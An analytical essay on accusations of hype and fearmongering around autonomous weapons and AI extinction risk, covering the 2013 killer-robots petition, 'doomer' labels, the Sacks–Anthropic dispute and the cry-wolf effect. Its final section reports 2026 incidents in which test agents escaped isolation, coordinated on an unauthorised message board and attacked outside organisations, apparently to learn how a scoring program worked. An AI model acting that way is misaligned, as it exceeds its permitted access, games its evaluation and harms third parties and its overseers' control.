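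## Charges of hype and fearmongering, and their effect on credibility

"Fearmongering" and "hype" are persuasive words too. A critic who uses them may mean that a technology is less dangerous than somebody claims, that the person warning about it wants to frighten people, or both.

A speaker's motives are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't refute it. They matter more when outsiders can't check the claim themselves, as when an AI company describes its unreleased models.

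### A petition email

In February 2013, Human Rights Watch emailed supporters asking them to sign a petition to President Obama against "killer robots". It warned that a killer robot might not realise that a child with a toy gun was no threat, or understand a mother pleading for the child's life, and ended the email with "Don't wait until it's too late." Wittes (2013), the editor of the national security blog Lawfare, printed the email in full in *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*.

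Wittes found the rhetoric extreme. He asked Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch, who had been debating the subject on the blog, whether this was the serious conversation he had wanted. Malinowski admitted that the email was "clearly over-simplified" and that armies were far from deploying robots that would meet mothers and children. But he argued that large organisations must sometimes "simplify and amplify", and compared "Ban killer robots!" to "Save Darfur!" He thought a petition shows policymakers that the public would be horrified by some outcome, and that a more thoughtful discussion can follow.

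Gregory McNeal answered him six days later in Forbes, and Wittes (2013) reprinted passages from the reply in *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"*. McNeal said that horrifying the public was a good description of a fear campaign, and accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics". He also denied that only fundraisers wrote this way, and quoted the organisation's experts using the same phrases in a video and an article.

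McNeal was right about that. But in one of the sentences he quoted, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch predicts that killer robots would be unable to distinguish adequately between combatants and civilians. The prediction would be the same if Goose had written "fully autonomous weapons", and an engineer could dispute it. In the reprinted passages, McNeal objects to the label but does not address the prediction.

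His complaint is stronger against the email. It urged readers to stop "this program before it is finished", which suggests a single project nearing completion. Malinowski's reply makes clear that no such weapon was close, so the email probably misinformed some of the people who signed.

Malinowski's defence also assumes that campaigners can use slogans with the public and careful language with specialists. But this email reached a Brookings employee and then the readers of a legal blog. Malinowski also joked in the specialist discussion, saying in an earlier reply on Lawfare that he wanted to believe his two critics weren't cyborgs sent from the future to prevent a ban.

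### Pathos, panic and crusades

At the first expert meeting in Geneva in 2014, Ronald Arkin said that the campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype", according to Good Authority. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) repeated the charge to computer scientists and asked for a discussion based on reason instead of fear. Yet his own article is full of pathos. He described soldiers "slaughtering civilians" through the ages and told his colleagues, "Do not turn your back on those innocents trapped in war", so he can't consistently object to emotional appeals as such.

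Arkin's case for the weapons doesn't depend on the insult. He argued that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, because it has no need to protect itself. It would also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret what they see to fit what they expect. Arkin named this as a factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He wanted to limit the weapons to narrow missions alongside soldiers, where they would be unlikely to meet civilians. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until researchers knew whether they could save civilian lives, and said he would not be averse to a ban if they could not.

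In practice, Arkin and the campaign both wanted governments to hold off on autonomous weapons for now. They disagreed mainly about what should happen if the technology improved. Human Rights Watch (2020) answered his argument with the campaign's argument that everyone involved could escape liability for unlawful deaths. That objection would still apply if the weapons made fewer mistakes, because someone would have to answer for those that remained.

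In *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs*, Chris Jenks, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, accused the campaign of inciting a "moral panic". Sociologists use this term for public alarm out of proportion to a threat, so proving one requires an independent measure of the threat. Nobody had such a measure for weapons that armies had barely begun to use. Without relying on one, Jenks also objected that since 1980 armies had used weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and that the campaign could not say which of them its ban would cover.

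Jenks's university publicised his objections to a ban under the headline *Skynet is already here*. He proposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons designed mainly to kill people, and the campaign later narrowed its own demand in the same direction. Whether or not Jenks influenced that change, his point about existing weapons, unlike the charge of "moral panic", identified a problem the campaign could fix.

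Other critics combined a factual point with an accusation. IEEE Spectrum's *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots* called "killer robots" an "intentionally deceptive term", because "killer" implies a motive and robots have only programming. The point about motives is fair, but it isn't evidence that campaigners meant to deceive anyone. Callender (2017), in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, described an "escalating crusade", and "crusade" suggests zealots who ignore evidence. He also made a claim that readers can check, that many AI experts think autonomous systems would often be better than humans in defensive roles.

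Campaigners also question motives. Human Rights Watch (2016) told diplomats in Geneva that five "fallacies" were slowing the talks, and that the delay was "possibly the intention". The first was the claim that delegates did not know what they were talking about. Some governments may have used the lack of a definition to delay, but others may sincerely have wanted to know what they were being asked to ban.

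### "Doomer" and related labels

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, or thinks it likely enough to worry about, while an optimist is a "boomer". "Doomer" covers people who put the chance of extinction at 5% and people who put it at 95%, although they may want very different policies. It also suggests a gloomy temperament, so a listener may dismiss the warning as a mood.

Some critics offer fuller explanations of why people believe in the danger. In his essay against AI regulation, Marc Andreessen called the belief a cult in a long tradition of groups that expect the end of the world. OODA Loop reported that Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, compared talk of extinction to "ghost stories". Others suspect status anxiety, reasoning that people who owe their position to their intelligence fear a more intelligent machine.

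| Charge | Claim about AI that evidence could test | What it implies about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" | None | Is gloomy by temperament |
| "Science fiction" | AI systems cannot do what the speaker describes | Confuses films with engineering |
| "Cult" | No observation could count against the prediction | Believes on faith |
| Status anxiety | None | Fears losing their standing |
| "Ghost stories" | The danger does not exist | Enjoys being frightened |
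| "Hype" | AI systems are less capable than the speaker claims | Wants attention or money |
| "Regulatory capture" | The proposed rules would favour large companies | Uses fear to get those rules |

Warnings about AI resemble apocalyptic religion in that they describe an end of the world, a few people who see it coming and sacrifices that might prevent it. But the same is true of warnings about nuclear war, so the resemblance can't be used to tell real dangers from imaginary ones. Promises that AI will end disease and poverty also resemble visions of paradise. Andreessen's complaint that the belief in AI catastrophe isn't testable is more useful, because a listener can ask the speaker what would change their mind.

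The status explanation also applies to skeptics. Someone who insists that no machine could ever match a human may be protecting human status, or their own.

In a speech at the United Nations in September 2023, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, responded to the charge that warnings about AI are science fiction. He cited the hundreds of AI developers and academics who had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, and called their view an "expert consensus". But the statement contains no estimate of how large the danger is, and researchers' estimates in that year's AI Impacts survey varied widely.

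The labels also poorly describe what the two camps disagree about. *Why They Disagree* used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk differed mainly in their premises about forecasts and causes. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed on the current state of the technology. They disagreed on how fast it would advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

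Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 supporting premises and optimistic ones had 5.47. A longer argument isn't necessarily better, but these figures don't suggest that the pessimists were only expressing a mood. The guests were mostly practised speakers, and the study could not show what had originally convinced them. Listeners are still better off examining the guests' forecasts, because they have no way to check the moods behind them.

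### Whether warnings of extinction are hype

The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology and presents them as frightening. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied the term to the 2023 pause letter, whose dramatic claims much of the Western press repeated uncritically. The essay argues that AI is dangerous mainly for other reasons, such as surveillance and data theft.

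A critic who makes this charge has to show that the borrowed claim is false. If AI systems are as capable as their makers say, repeating the makers' claim isn't hype. Critics of surveillance can also repeat hype if they believe a vendor's boast that its cameras recognise everyone.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the claims in 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI and existential risk. They selected the papers from 233 results after searching two academic databases in September 2024. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. Many papers linked loss of control to consciousness or feelings. One predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality".

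Readers can check the criticism against these papers, and it shows that a good deal of weak work has passed peer review. It is less informative about the best arguments for the danger, partly because Bareis and colleagues excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they note dominate the debate. Also, an argument based on badly specified goals doesn't require a conscious machine.

They are also careless about who believes what. They write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking, although Andreessen is one of that agenda's best-known opponents. The mistake is easy to make if one thinks of wealthy technologists as a group with a single ideology.

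### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of fearmongering about AI after Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a speech in which he called AI a creature and described himself as "deeply afraid". On 14 October 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

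*Regulatory capture* usually means that an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests rather than restrain it. In Sacks's version, a large company frightens lawmakers into passing rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei also rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vance. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company too (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Clark and Amodei told the public that Anthropic isn't hostile to the government, but their replies don't help anyone judge whether Clark is right to be afraid.

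Sacks's claim about startups can be tested, because laws specify whom they apply to. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California AI safety law that places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Few startups earn that much, so this law is a poor example of the strategy Sacks described. A defender of Sacks could reply that startups would still suffer if fifty states passed different laws, or that the law requires little change from Anthropic because it already publishes safety policies. Both replies are about the effects of regulation and can be assessed without knowing what Clark feels.

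404 Media describes Sacks as a venture capitalist as well as an official, and venture capitalists make money when startups grow. Self-interest is therefore a reason to check his claims, as it is for Clark's because of Anthropic's size.

### Whether alarm cost campaigners a treaty

Some scholars who don't oppose a ban on autonomous weapons think the campaign's strong language was counterproductive. In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) blamed "over-securitisation" for the campaign's failure to win a treaty in ten years, when the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each succeeded in much less time.

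The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver call it *securitisation* when someone presents an issue as an existential threat that requires emergency measures. In Solovyeva and Hynek's account, advocates over-securitise a problem when they make it appear far more urgent than an expert debate would suggest, whether or not they intend to distort it. They describe two ways in which this happened:

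- *Hybridisation*: the campaign brought together more and more kinds of supporters, and some of its experts became activists. Its message became more emotional and less consistent.
- *Grafting*: campaigners attached autonomous weapons to other fears, to legal precedents and even to science fiction. Each connection made the weapons more alarming, but also made it harder to see what the campaign was about.

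The public therefore heard about machines that kill without human supervision, while armies were developing weapons that people would still switch on and usually monitor. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that leading military powers exploited this gap. In 2018, for instance, Russia proposed defining fully autonomous weapons as those that work "without any participation of an operator". Since somebody nearly always activates a weapon, a state could ban everything that fits this definition and give up almost nothing.

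Part of the gap comes from Solovyeva and Hynek's own definition. They count only weapons that can select and attack a human being, and that adapt instead of following a script. This excludes the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars within limits that people set beforehand. The provisional description by the states' expert group in Geneva includes neither condition, so a weapon like the Harpy could well fit it. By that standard, the campaign was warning about something less imaginary than Solovyeva and Hynek suggest.

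Government support for restricting autonomous weapons grew between 2015 and 2026, which suggests that exaggeration did not drive governments away. At the second expert meeting in 2015, only a small group of states, including Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan, called for a ban, according to the Arms Control Association. By May 2020, 30 states did, and by 2026 around 100 countries favoured binding rules. The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because binding rules can be weaker than a ban. The campaign had also narrowed its demand by then, so Solovyeva and Hynek could argue that a more modest goal helped.

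The CCW's consensus rule explains more of the failure, because it let a few opponents hold up in Geneva what a large majority had supported in the UN General Assembly. But the rule blocks a treaty only when some government is determined to block it. States banned blinding lasers under the same rule once the United States had stopped opposing the ban.

A government that expects a military advantage from autonomous weapons will probably oppose a ban even if campaigners argue for it in dry legal language. Five years into the campaign, its coordinator at Human Rights Watch wrote that the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom were still funding weapons with less and less human control. Expected military advantage also helps explain why Austria and Russia reacted so differently to much the same message, which over-securitisation alone cannot explain.

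Solovyeva and Hynek may still be right about a smaller effect. References to the Terminator gave opponents an easy reply, and a state that can ridicule a proposal can reject it with less diplomatic damage. To show that this mattered, researchers would have to find undecided governments that turned away because they thought the campaign was exaggerating. Solovyeva and Hynek report that the campaign's message hardly changed in ten years, so they had no calmer period for comparison. They recommend an expert debate that seeks the minimum everyone can accept. The states' expert group has been having much of that debate for years, and it hasn't produced a treaty either.

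### Crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf attacks. Psychologists use the term *cry-wolf effect* when people pay less attention to warnings after experiencing false alarms.

Some of the best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared parts of the United States and estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people where the proportion of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Those places may also have differed in other ways. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn ran an experiment in which participants decided whether to treat roads against ice. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference to how often participants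 followed the advice they received, but telling them the probability of freezing did.

It is much less clear what would count as a false alarm about AI or autonomous weapons than about a tornado. A tornado warning covers a particular place for perhaps an hour, and by evening everyone knows whether it was right. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 fails if it hasn't happened by 2031, but without a date there is no point at which it fails. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, so it can't turn out to be false until somebody builds a superintelligence.

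A warning about a probability is hard to refute. If experts warn of ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them will happen. The experts could have been right about every probability and still seem to have raised false alarms. A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired a great deal of software that might have misread the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that they had never been in danger. It is still hard to say how much trouble the repairs prevented.

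People may lose trust in a warning even when nothing has refuted it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation wrote that the "continued absence of a dystopian superintelligence" had led to a backlash, and cited the change from Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The pause letter and the statement on extinction had given no date for a superintelligence, so its absence in 2025 contradicted neither. The summit's new name may also reflect the new host and hopes of economic growth more than disappointment with the warnings.

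The 2013 petition email shows how a campaign can damage its credibility by setting a deadline. It warned that there would soon be "no going back", yet in November 2026 Human Rights Watch was still calling for a treaty. A critic can fairly say that the email exaggerated the urgency, but this doesn't make the weapons safe. Campaigners could protect their credibility by stating what would end the chance of a ban, such as a certain number of armies adopting the weapons.

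Advocates may worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Trust fell only slightly when a text included uncertainty, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. The texts were about subjects such as migration and global warming, not extinction. Still, the result suggests that Geoffrey Hinton lost little trust by giving a range of 10 to 20% for the risk of extinction. To learn whether repeated warnings about AI reduce public trust, researchers would have to survey the same people for years, as predictions with specific dates came true or failed.

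### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company outside their test. Until then, a critic could plausibly dismiss the idea of such an attack as science fiction. METR reported that about 700 agents took part, from a group of about 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

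METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. This is closer to Clark's boat, which drove in circles because its designers had rewarded points, than to the uprising of hateful machines that Fortune's headline about a "rogue AI attack" suggests. The agents could reach outside systems only because people had failed to isolate them, so the incident was also an ordinary security failure.

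The attack supports the worry that people may not notice what their systems are doing. It ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The company then moved to contain them. People lost track of the agents for a time, which is much less serious than permanently losing control of them.

How much the attack should change someone's estimate of extinction depends on what they already expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic had put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000, and had thought there was only a 20% chance that agents would ever attack targets outside their tests. If she regards such attacks as a necessary first step towards extinction and leaves her view of the later steps unchanged, her estimate should rise to

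0.001 / 0.20 = 0.005,

or 5 in 1,000. Someone who had thought the first step 90% likely should hardly change their estimate at all. The sceptic might also revise the later steps, since 700 agents working together would be harder to stop than one. But the attack provides no direct evidence that AI systems could survive a determined effort to shut them down, or kill people on a large scale.

The incidents are also relevant to the accusation that companies use fear to sell their products. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. A company that exaggerated the danger only to attract customers would have little reason to withhold the product from them. But by then OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack,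 so its decision is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been a year earlier.
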